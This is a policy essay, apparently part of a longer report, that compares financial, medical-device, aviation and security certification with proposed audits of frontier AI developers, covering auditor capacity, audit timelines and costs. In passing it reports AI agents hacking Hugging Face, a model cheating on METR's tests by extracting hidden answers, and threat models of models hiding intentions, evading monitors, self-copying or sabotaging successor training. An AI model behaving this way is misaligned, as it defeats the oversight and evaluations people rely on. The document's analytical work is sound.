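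Suppose Larkfield reports that it had $400 million in the bank on 31 December. Accounting rules define cash, the balance is for a single date, and an auditor can ask the bank to confirm it. Larkfield's claim that its monitoring catches 95% of escape attempts is much harder to check. No accepted rule defines what counts as an attempt or sets how difficult the test attempts should be. The monitoring may change the following week, and nobody outside Larkfield has a record of the attempts the monitoring missed.

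Financial audits also require difficult judgements, such as how many of a bank's loans will go unpaid. Inadequate testing of estimates was among the most common deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025. An AI audit would consist largely of such judgements, with fewer items that can be confirmed as directly as a bank balance.

Financial and AI audits also differ in how long their conclusions stay correct. A company's accounts for 2026 describe a year that is over, so an opinion on them can stay correct. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. American regulators, meanwhile, are considering letting public companies report less often, every six months instead of every quarter. Corso (2026), in *PCAOB To Consider Easing Path To Semiannual Reporting*, reports that the PCAOB may adjust its own rules to make this easier.

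Financial and AI auditors differ most in how much error they can tolerate. If an accountant checks 60 randomly chosen invoices and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the invoices are wrong. This may be good enough if the mistakes are too small to change the company's profit much. But if Larkfield's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, a dangerous failure that occurs in one session in 10,000 would happen about once a day. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that, Osterby would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a single failure. An AI auditor therefore cannot use the accountant's standard of material error, and has to search directly for the worst failures instead of relying on a random sample.

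### What AI oversight could copy

Public inspection of auditors has the best evidence behind it, and inspecting every audit would be easier in AI. Logothetis said that the PCAOB selects about 55 audits out of thousands. There are so few frontier developers that an AI inspector could examine every audit every year. The inspector should also have access to the developer's systems, because an auditor's file cannot show what the developer concealed from the auditor.

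Logothetis wants PCAOB inspectors to focus more on each firm's firm-wide quality controls. He compared this to aviation regulators, who check an airline's maintenance records and procedures instead of inspecting a sample of its planes. He also said that firms "send an army of people" to review the files of clients they expect inspectors to choose, which suggests that the inspected files may be better than the rest. Checking firm-wide controls would reduce this problem, but an inspector of AI auditors would still need to repeat some of their tests, because an auditor with good procedures can still run tests that are too easy.

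The rule about evidence also suits AI auditing. An auditor must have enough evidence when it signs its opinion, so Osterby could not wait for an accident and then assemble a justification. The file should also record disagreements inside the firm. If Osterby's best tester thought the staged escapes were too crude, the partner who manages the Larkfield contract should not be able to overrule her alone, as the Enron partner overruled Andersen's experts. In public company audits, a second partner must already approve the opinion before the firm releases it, and AI auditors could adopt the same practice.

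Rotating individual auditors would be more practical than rotating firms, because there may be only three or four qualified firms. But five years would be too long for a lead AI auditor to stay in the role, since the developer might have replaced its models and controls several times by then.

Audit committees would need more changes. The White House Accord calls for a board committee that receives auditors' reports, but it does not call for that committee to choose and pay the auditor, a power that Sarbanes-Oxley took away from managers. A committee with that power could also ask Osterby what its inspectors had found. Audit committees can already ask their accountants this, including about findings that the PCAOB has not published. However, directors mainly serve shareholders, who have a strong interest in accurate accounts but could profit from a release that puts other people at risk.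 Brundage and colleagues would give boards the full, unredacted audit report and, in some cases, send it to regulators too. Reports on risks to the public should normally go to a regulator, because a committee that wanted an early release could otherwise withhold the worst findings.

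## What accredited product and security certification shows

Financial auditors mostly check what a company has already done. In some other industries, an approved body must check a product before it can be sold, or a supplier before it can win a contract. This is closer to what many people want for frontier AI. Europe certifies medical devices this way, and the United States has similar systems for aircraft, encryption software and the computer security of defence suppliers. Finding enough qualified people to do the checking has been difficult in all four cases.

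### Medical devices and the PIP scandal

A company that wants to sell a pacemaker in the European Union needs a certificate from a notified body, a certifier (usually private) that a national authority has designated for particular kinds of device. Experts from the European Commission and other member states take part in the authority's assessment of each applicant, which makes it harder for a lenient country to admit a weak certifier. The authority must reassess the notified body at least once a year and can restrict or withdraw its designation. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.

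Europe tightened these rules after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which had approved PIP's quality system, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected the company's business records. PIP's founder told police that he had ordered staff to hide the silicone from the certifier. Purchase records might have exposed the fraud, much as Osterby used billing records to look for test environments missing from Larkfield's list.

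PIP became insolvent, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that the court found a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

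*Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) notes that the court recognised that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from it. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* explains that a French court had found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected similar claims. Germany's highest civil court accepted in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

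The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which replaced the old rules, requires notified bodies to inspect manufacturers at least once a year and to visit unannounced at least once every five years. A law on AI auditors should be as specific about the minimum work they must do. Such detail matters even more under the FRONTIER Act, because its immunity for licensed verifiers would leave courts little chance to fill gaps later.

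### The shortage of notified bodies

The 2017 regulation also required every existing notified body to reapply for designation. National authorities did not designate the first one until January 2019. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' trade association, counts 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The EU postponed the regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules had until May 2024 at the latest to replace them.

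The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission paid for, gives these running totals:

| | Applications since the start | Certificates issued since the start |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2021** | 1,840 | 224 |
| **October 2022** | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| **February 2024** | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| **February 2025** | 28,489 | 12,177 |
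| **February 2026** | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference between the columns does not measure the queue, because the applications include finished cases, refusals, withdrawals and requests to change existing certificates. But the October 2022 totals alarmed officials. Notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates, and the Commission calculated that about 17,000 old ones would expire in the first five months of 2024. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

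The extension kept useful devices in hospitals. It also lets manufacturers keep selling some devices under the weaker rules for up to 11 years after the EU replaced those rules.

Certification is still slow. In February 2026, 51% of the notified bodies that had issued a combined certificate for a product and its maker's quality system said a new one took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract. Another 31% said 19 to 24 months, and 10% said longer. Before that, manufacturers often spend weeks or months reaching a contract.

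More certifiers would solve only part of this problem. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies for medical devices told the Austrian institute that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. The notified bodies cited incomplete applications as a reason for refusal 131 times and their own lack of resources 30 times. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises an earlier round of the survey, attributes 58% of the processing time to manufacturers and 42% to notified bodies.

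The number of designated bodies is also a poor measure of capacity. By the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. An AI regulator could likewise announce ten accredited auditors when only two could examine a frontier developer.

A study for the Commission found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the stricter rules, according to RAPS's *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The figure doesn't show how many of the abandoned products were unsafe, in which case patients benefit, and how many were merely unprofitable to certify, in which case patients lose out.

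### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to it directly. In the 2000s it began authorising a unit within the company instead, and the company's managers chose and supervised the unit's members. During the development of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

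Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the FAA.

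The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries separately found signs of the same pressure. The panel also found that the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete system, partly because information about it was scattered among separate documents.

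These findings do not show that delegation always fails. Flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, and Boeing's engineers knew more about the plane than any outside inspector could. The weakness was that the people acting for the FAA depended on Boeing managers for pay and promotion while the company was competing with Airbus to deliver a new plane.

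In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual members of these units and barred companies from interfering with their work. But in 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation, particularly through decisions about salaries and who would be furloughed first. The FAA had also taken back responsibility for issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates for some planes in alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare planes that Boeing approves with planes it inspects itself.

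A government without enough AI evaluators could copy this system and let Larkfield's safety team approve Larkfield's models. The team would have excellent access and the government would save money, but a tester who found a problem two days before a release would have to report it against the wishes of the people who set her salary. An embedded evaluator from Osterby would also face pressure, as METR and Apollo Research do, but Larkfield could not demote her.

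### The Pentagon's 105 assessors

The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because it could not rely on defence contractors to assess their own security. A private accreditation body, the Cyber AB, authorises firms to assess contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, usually against 110 published requirements known as Level 2.

HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* explains that the Pentagon introduced the programme in 2020 and redesigned it the following year, cutting five levels to three and letting more contractors assess themselves. After years of rule-making, the first phase began in late 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required an outside certificate for many contracts, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July.

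A shortage of assessors seems to be part of the reason. PreVeil, a security company, quotes Matt Travis, the head of the Cyber AB, on the 105 authorised assessment firms and puts the number of Level 2 certificates at about 1,600 in June 2026. According to Ancitus, another firm in the business, the Pentagon estimated that more than 76,000 contractors would need a Level 2 certificate, which is over 700 for each assessment firm. In a memorandum quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, the Pentagon blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity".

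But many assessors had too few clients. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* says that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 but had capacity for 1,496, and that too few contractors were ready for an assessment. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* expected 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a year earlier than the Pentagon had forecast. Both companies sell services to contractors seeking certificates, so they had an interest in the programme's survival.

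Assessors had more capacity than they were using in 2026 but less than the full rule would eventually have required, which helps reconcile these claims. At 125 certificates a month, it would take about 50 years to certify 76,000 contractors, and at 1,496 a month, about four years. But a Level 2 certificate lasts only three years, so keeping all 76,000 certified would require about 2,100 assessments a month.

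Outside assessments are also only part of the cost. A five-person company told Congress that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessor and any repairs needed, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes Pentagon summaries of 997 responses to the department's review. Many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Contractors would still face most of these costs if they assessed themselves honestly.

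By late November 2026 the second phase had not restarted. The Pentagon had told its contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments, including from existing contracts (National Law Review, *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*). Contractors still have to meet the underlying security rules. The Pentagon's task force has discussed a narrower second phase, but the Pentagon has not approved one or set a date. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a scheme that depends less on checks at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

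The return to self-assessment risks leaving basic failures undetected, such as a missing security plan that an outside assessor might notice within a day. In November 2026 the defence contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle government allegations about their cybersecurity. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the allegations included inaccurate assessments and missing security plans, and that the alleged false claims for payment ran from January 2018 to October 2024.

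Many contractors have continued with certification anyway. In a survey by the assessment firm Redspin, 78.2% of respondents already had a certificate or were still working towards one, and only 23.3% of large contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin benefits from such answers, and its respondents may be unusually committed to security. Still, customers can sustain some demand for independent checks after a government withdraws its own requirement.

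### Encryption software and the problem of patches

The closest parallel to re-auditing an updated AI model is a scheme for encryption software. When US government agencies encrypt sensitive unclassified information, the part of the product that does the encryption, called a cryptographic module, must be validated under the FIPS 140 standard. An accredited private laboratory tests the module and sends a report to a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner. Government reviewers check the report, put any questions to the laboratory, and issue the certificate.

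Certification can take longer than the software stays current. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the internet uses, released version 3.0 in September 2021, and NIST certified its cryptographic module almost a year later. Version 3.1.2 came out in August 2023 and was certified about 19 months later, on 11 March 2025. By then the project had released three newer series, and it stopped supporting the 3.1 series three days later.

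Adding laboratories would not shorten this wait much if the delay is in the government's review. In 2024 NIST began clearing its backlog with interim certificates, which require only a lighter review and last two years instead of the usual five. An AI regulator that had to approve every private auditor's report could create the same bottleneck, however many auditors it accredited.

A certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. When a supplier patches a flaw in a certified module, a government agency that is required to use certified software must either break that rule by installing the patch or remain open to attack until the patched version is certified.

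NIST reduces this problem in several ways. If a change does not affect security, the supplier can report it without repeating the full set of tests. A patch for a publicly known vulnerability can go through a faster process that focuses on the fix. Larger changes need more testing, and beyond a certain point the supplier must start again. Under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, that point was a change to about 30% of the module's security features.

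A January 2025 policy from FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US agencies, lets providers use patched versions of validated modules in some circumstances, so that they don't have to leave a known flaw in place to keep a certificate.

OpenSSL's cryptographic module is also a separate component, so an agency can keep the certified module while updating the rest of the library. A developer could separate some AI controls in the same way. For example, Larkfield could replace its agent without changing the software that monitors it. But the old certificate would be less informative to an insurer than in OpenSSL's case, because the new agent might have learned to evade the old monitoring.

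A percentage threshold like NIST's would also be hard to apply to a model. An engineer can list the security features she has changed in an encryption module. But brief fine-tuning might alter every weight in a model slightly without affecting its dangerous skills, or alter very few and remove its refusal to help with cyberattacks. The regulator would have to judge a change by its effects, and measuring these may require repeating much of the original evaluation.

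### When the requirement comes before the auditors

European authorities and the Pentagon set deadlines for compulsory certification before there were enough certifiers to issue the certificates or enough applicants ready to apply. Enforcing the deadlines would have kept European hospitals from buying devices and denied Pentagon contracts to useful suppliers, so both delayed them. The FAA avoided a queue by relying on manufacturers' employees, which made its checks less independent. NIST kept both its outside laboratories and its own review, and its applicants waited.

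Any of these could happen with AI. If the law barred Larkfield from releasing a model without a certificate and no auditor was free for six months, Larkfield would ask for an extension, and customers waiting for the model would probably support it. If officials refused, they could seem to be punishing Larkfield for a shortage it did not cause, but granting the extension would teach every developer that booking an auditor early is a waste of money. The contractors that paid for CMMC certificates before July 2026 already have some reason to feel that paying early was a waste.

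A scheme limited to frontier AI developers would be much less likely to produce a long queue of applicants, because there are only a few such developers, while Europe had thousands of manufacturers to deal with and the Pentagon had tens of thousands of contractors. Delays would come more from the difficulty of each audit and the small number of people who can do one.

### Phasing and surveillance

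The EU's experience with medical devices also supports introducing requirements early, as long as they come in stages. The number of designated notified bodies rose from 18 in 2020 to 52 by February 2026, and the number of certificates rose about 80-fold in five years. Certifiers had little reason to hire staff and seek designation under the new regulation until manufacturers had to follow it, so the EU might still have too few certifiers if it had waited for enough of them before passing the law.

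The 2023 extension was better designed than a simple postponement because manufacturers qualified only if they applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed a contract by that September. The Austrian institute recorded 5,563 new applications between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two of its surveys. An AI law could likewise set one deadline for a developer to sign a contract with an accredited auditor, a later one for a limited audit of a few controls, and a third for the full audit. At each deadline, officials could see whether developers or auditors were falling behind while there was still time to act.

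Europe's increase in capacity still came too late for the original deadline, so a phased introduction needs a rule for when auditors are scarce. The FRONTIER Act's open-ended wait for a licensed auditor would prevent a queue at the start but could postpone the duty indefinitely. A better rule might require a narrower audit on a fixed date if no auditor can yet do the full one. Larkfield might then have to let Osterby test its monitoring in January even if nobody could assess its biological risks until summer.

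Surveillance between audits could also prevent a certificate from staying valid after the product has changed. In addition to the yearly inspections, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report substantial changes. The PIP case suggests that some visits have to be unannounced, because a dishonest company can prepare for visits it knows about. Inspectors also need records from outside the company, such as suppliers' invoices.

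This work needs the same scarce staff as the original audits. Of the 32,898 applications that notified bodies had received by February 2026, 9,724 were for changes to certificates they had already issued. These devices change much less often than AI models do. Automatic monitoring could cover some routine checks, such as whether Larkfield's alarms still work in every test environment. Osterby's staff could then visit when the monitoring showed a problem, and on a few days each year that Larkfield could not predict.

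## How long audits take and how often models are released

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The five releases spanned 111 days. The gap between consecutive releases averaged about 28 days and shrank from 45 days to six.

The average overstates the pace for some customers, because these models belong to three product lines. A hospital that used only Opus had 60 days between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and a company that used only Fable had 84 days between versions. An auditor responsible for the whole developer has to keep up with all three lines.

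Apollo Research has planned four months for its assessment at OpenAI. An assessment of that length begun on the day Anthropic released Fable 5 would have finished around 7 October, and by then Anthropic had released the other four models.

### How long outside assessments have taken

Evaluators do not always disclose how long they had. METR, for example, listed the kinds of access it received for its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the number of days. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account, covering the work from the first draft to publication. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, gives the completion dates of later projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the planned lengths of work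 announced in November 2026.

| Assessment | Evaluators' staff | Time for the work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR's review of Anthropic's summer 2025 risk report** | A small team | 69 days, from 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| **METR's first report on four companies** | Not disclosed | Four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 19 May, 64 days later |
| **METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring** | One | Three weeks | 26 March 2026 |
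| **METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring** | Two | Three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August 2026 | 22 October, 72 days later |
| **METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach** | Three | Six days on site | 26 August 2026 |
| **METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report** | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the risk report |
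| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Not disclosed | Six weeks | Planned |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Six | Four months | Two reports planned |

These projects differ too much for an average to be useful. Some reviewed a document Anthropic had written, while others attacked a monitoring system. None was a full audit of a company, which would probably take longer than most of them.

The release date limits how long pre-release tests can last. METR published a summary of its tests of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model. If METR had found something puzzling on 20 September, it would have had two days to work out what it meant, unless Anthropic had agreed to delay the release.

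### Where the time goes

An auditor can wait weeks to see any evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic published its terms with METR 33 days later, and OpenAI announced its four agreements after 65 days. Much of this delay was probably a one-off, caused by negotiating a new kind of contract.

Access can also be slow after an audit begins. In 2025, METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers to its questionnaire by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them privately, but after ten weeks of work on the review, METR had interviewed only one.

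Testing has been fairly short. Both tests of monitoring systems took three weeks, and the models in the four-company report came from a four-week period. Analysis takes longer because the first answers raise more questions. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on Claude's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, a few of them new.

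Agreeing on what to publish comes last. For the four-company report, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its confidential information could appear in the public one. METR sent the companies a nearly finished draft a week before publication. It contested relatively few redactions, partly to protect its working relationships, so an auditor that contested more might have needed longer than 64 days. OpenAI's monitoring test took even longer to publish, perhaps because the testers had found new vulnerabilities that OpenAI needed to fix before anyone described them.

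Hiring more auditors would shorten only some of these stages. Suppose Osterby spends 30 days of a 120-day audit of Larkfield waiting for access, 60 on testing and analysis, and 30 arguing about redactions. Doubling its team would cut the audit only to 90 days, even if the work divided perfectly. Settling the access and redaction rules before the audit began might save almost as much time.

### How many auditors one developer would need

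The average number of audits open at once equals the length of an audit divided by the time between releases. With 120-day audits and a release every 28 days, about 4.3 audits would be open at any time. If each audit needed six people, as Apollo's assessment does, one developer would keep about 26 auditors busy.

This is only an illustration, and probably a high estimate for routine releases. Apollo is examining OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use of models rather than a single release, and some of what it learns will apply to more than one model. Some evidence about one version also applies to the next. If Larkfield releases a new agent but keeps the same night staff and rules for answering alarms, Osterby won't have to examine them from the beginning, but it will need to stage some new escapes.

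The estimate changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Average audit | Release interval | Audits open at once | Auditors, at six per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A four-month audit of every release** | 120 days | 28 days | 4.3 | 26 |
| **The same, but only for the Opus line** | 120 days | 60 days | 2.0 | 12 |
| **One four-month audit, then three 30-day audits that reuse its evidence** | 52.5 days | 28 days | 1.9 | 11 |
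| **A six-week audit of every release, the length of Transluce's pilot** | 42 days | 28 days | 1.5 | 9 |
| **A four-month audit of every release at September's pace** | 120 days | 13.5 days | 8.9 | 53 |

Reusing evidence from earlier audits more than halves the number of auditors needed, but it helps only if auditors can tell which evidence a new version has made obsolete.

The figures also leave out managers, holidays, the weeks between jobs and any second team that repeats part of the work. They cover only the wait for an audit to start. With 26 auditors, Osterby could start auditing every Larkfield release on time, but each report would still arrive four months later, when customers might be using a model four versions newer.

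### Whether enough auditors exist

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had at most 50 staff and Apollo at most 20. A developer that needed 26 auditors would therefore need more people than Apollo had and more than half as many as METR had. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models at that developer's pace, they would need about 103 auditors in total. METR and Apollo together had at most 70 staff, and not all of them were evaluators.

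Both organisations have since grown. METR hired researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and policy staff between March and June, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research announced a new office in Washington and plans to hire more staff later in the year. Britain's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, is the largest public source of expertise, but it also does research for the government. The EU appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts in June, but the panel is not a body of auditors. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), it can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents.

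Existing commitments fill much of evaluators' time. In late 2025, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and summarised its advice on the risks of a model that OpenAI had made freely available. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, METR published its tests of Opus 5.5, two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and the test of OpenAI's monitoring. It also gave written testimony to the Senate.

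METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on models in 2025 but only two in 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5. The list therefore includes one of Anthropic's five summer and autumn releases, although METR may have tested others without publishing a report. The drop is partly deliberate, because METR has moved towards periodic assessments of whole companies, which it considers much more promising for judging the risk that models pursue aims of their own.

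Money is probably no longer the main limit on hiring. In its *18 Month Update* (2024), Apollo Research reported that fundraising was taking up a lot of its leaders' time. It had hired five full-time staff in six months. At that rate, adding 26 people would take more than two and a half years. By contrast, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Evaluators should now be able to hire faster, but AI companies want to hire the same people and sometimes to buy the organisations they work for. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

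### Computing power

Auditors also need a lot of computing power. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. TNW reports that this used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the credits for free, but their value is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit, including staff.

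The theft of METR's key to public models also gives a sense of the scale. METR (2026) disclosed that the attacker used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, which METR did not notice at first. The developer had given METR these credits for free as well.

If each of 13 audits a year needed $400,000 of computing, the computing to audit one developer would cost $5.2 million a year. A large developer could easily pay this, and a well-funded evaluator perhaps could, but a university group could not. The total is very rough because audits vary so much. For example, staging 200 escapes might cost far less than reading the records of 1,200 agents.

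In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI supplied both the credits and the model that read the evidence, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They could have used a competitor's model, but OpenAI would have had good reason to object to sending its internal records to a rival. An open-weight model run on the auditor's own computers would avoid both problems, though it might be worse at reading the evidence.

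### What delay costs

Semafor cited the $400,000 price to question whether overseeing frontier AI was affordable at all, and argued that laws such as SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. The price is a weak objection for the biggest companies, which could lose much more money waiting for an audit. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of spending over three years, and $400,000 is 0.004% of that.

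How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends largely on whether its rivals wait too. If Larkfield alone held back each model for 120 days, its newest agent would compete with models that had been through several more rounds of improvement, and customers would leave. If a rule made its rivals wait too, Larkfield would keep most of those customers and receive the income later, though foreign developers outside the rule would still gain. A long audit is therefore much harder for one company to volunteer for than for all of them to accept together.

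While an audit delays a release, users go without the new model's improvements, including those to safety. For example, Larkfield's current agent might expose a password in one session out of 10,000, and its replacement in one out of 100,000. At 10,000 sessions a day, customers would suffer about 120 exposures during a four-month audit of the replacement, compared with about 12 if Larkfield released it immediately. The delay would be justified only if it gave the auditor a reasonable chance of finding a more serious problem in the replacement.

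Waiting for an audit is hardest on a small company with one product. Larkfield can keep selling its current agent during the audit, but a start-up that spends $2 million a month and has nothing else to sell would spend $8 million before its first sale. The revenue and spending thresholds in the Illinois and federal bills would exempt most such companies, but they could still face the cost if hospitals and insurers came to expect an audit from every supplier.

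### What haste costs

The Hugging Face investigation is the clearest example of how a short visit can weaken an assessment. OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. If the three had only read messages, for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds per message.

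They had AI agents do most of the reading, and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, called the work a "slop-vestigation" and wrote that the agents' analyses often missed important details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that the human time had been "completely inadequate". The investigation still produced a 91-page report detailing how the agents had worked together, but readers cannot tell what a slower investigation would have found in the other messages.

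SecureBio narrowed its tests of OpenAI's Astra and then had less time for them than OpenAI had agreed to. Apollo declined to draw a firm conclusion from its tests of Opus 4.6 without substantial further experiments.

Unexpected problems in testing can leave an evaluator without a reliable result. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same method, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI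 to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR did not blame a lack of time, but an evaluator with another month could have written tasks that were harder to cheat on.

A slower review can also find weaknesses in a developer's own safety case. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This was a criticism of the evidence and does not mean the risk was high. The public had been using the model for more than two months when the review was published.

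The cost of a missed fault is harder to estimate than the cost of a late release. Suppose another 30 days of auditing would cost Larkfield and its customers $100 million, and a disaster would cost $50 billion. The extra month would be worth it if it reduced the chance of the disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. No auditor can measure a change that small, so the decision would rest on judgement. Larkfield's judgement would be a poor guide because the company would bear much of the cost of waiting, while other people would bear most of the cost of the disaster.

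More time before release would also do little to prevent harm that a model causes before it is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public can. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. If Larkfield postponed a release by 120 days but let its own engineers use the agent throughout, customers would wait longer and the agent could still do either of these things.

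## Fitting audits to continual releases, and who can stop one

If a full audit takes four months and a developer releases a model every four weeks, each report will describe a model that customers have already replaced. Most proposals to fix this either change what triggers an audit or reduce how much the auditor repeats each time.

### When to audit

The simplest change is to audit the company once a year instead of each model. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* for overseeing the company instead of the model, though he does not propose a yearly schedule. He argues that developers produce many models and that future models may keep learning after release, so their weights could change every hour and differ between users. A rule about "the model" would then have nothing fixed to apply to, but an auditor could still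 examine the company's decisions and its internal use of AI. Ball disclosed in the essay that he was affiliated with Fathom and about to join OpenAI. Both organisations support some form of private verification.

Yearly audits don't require any release to wait, but a developer that released a model every 28 days would release about 13 between audits. A hospital buying the ninth model would learn little about it from the last audit report.

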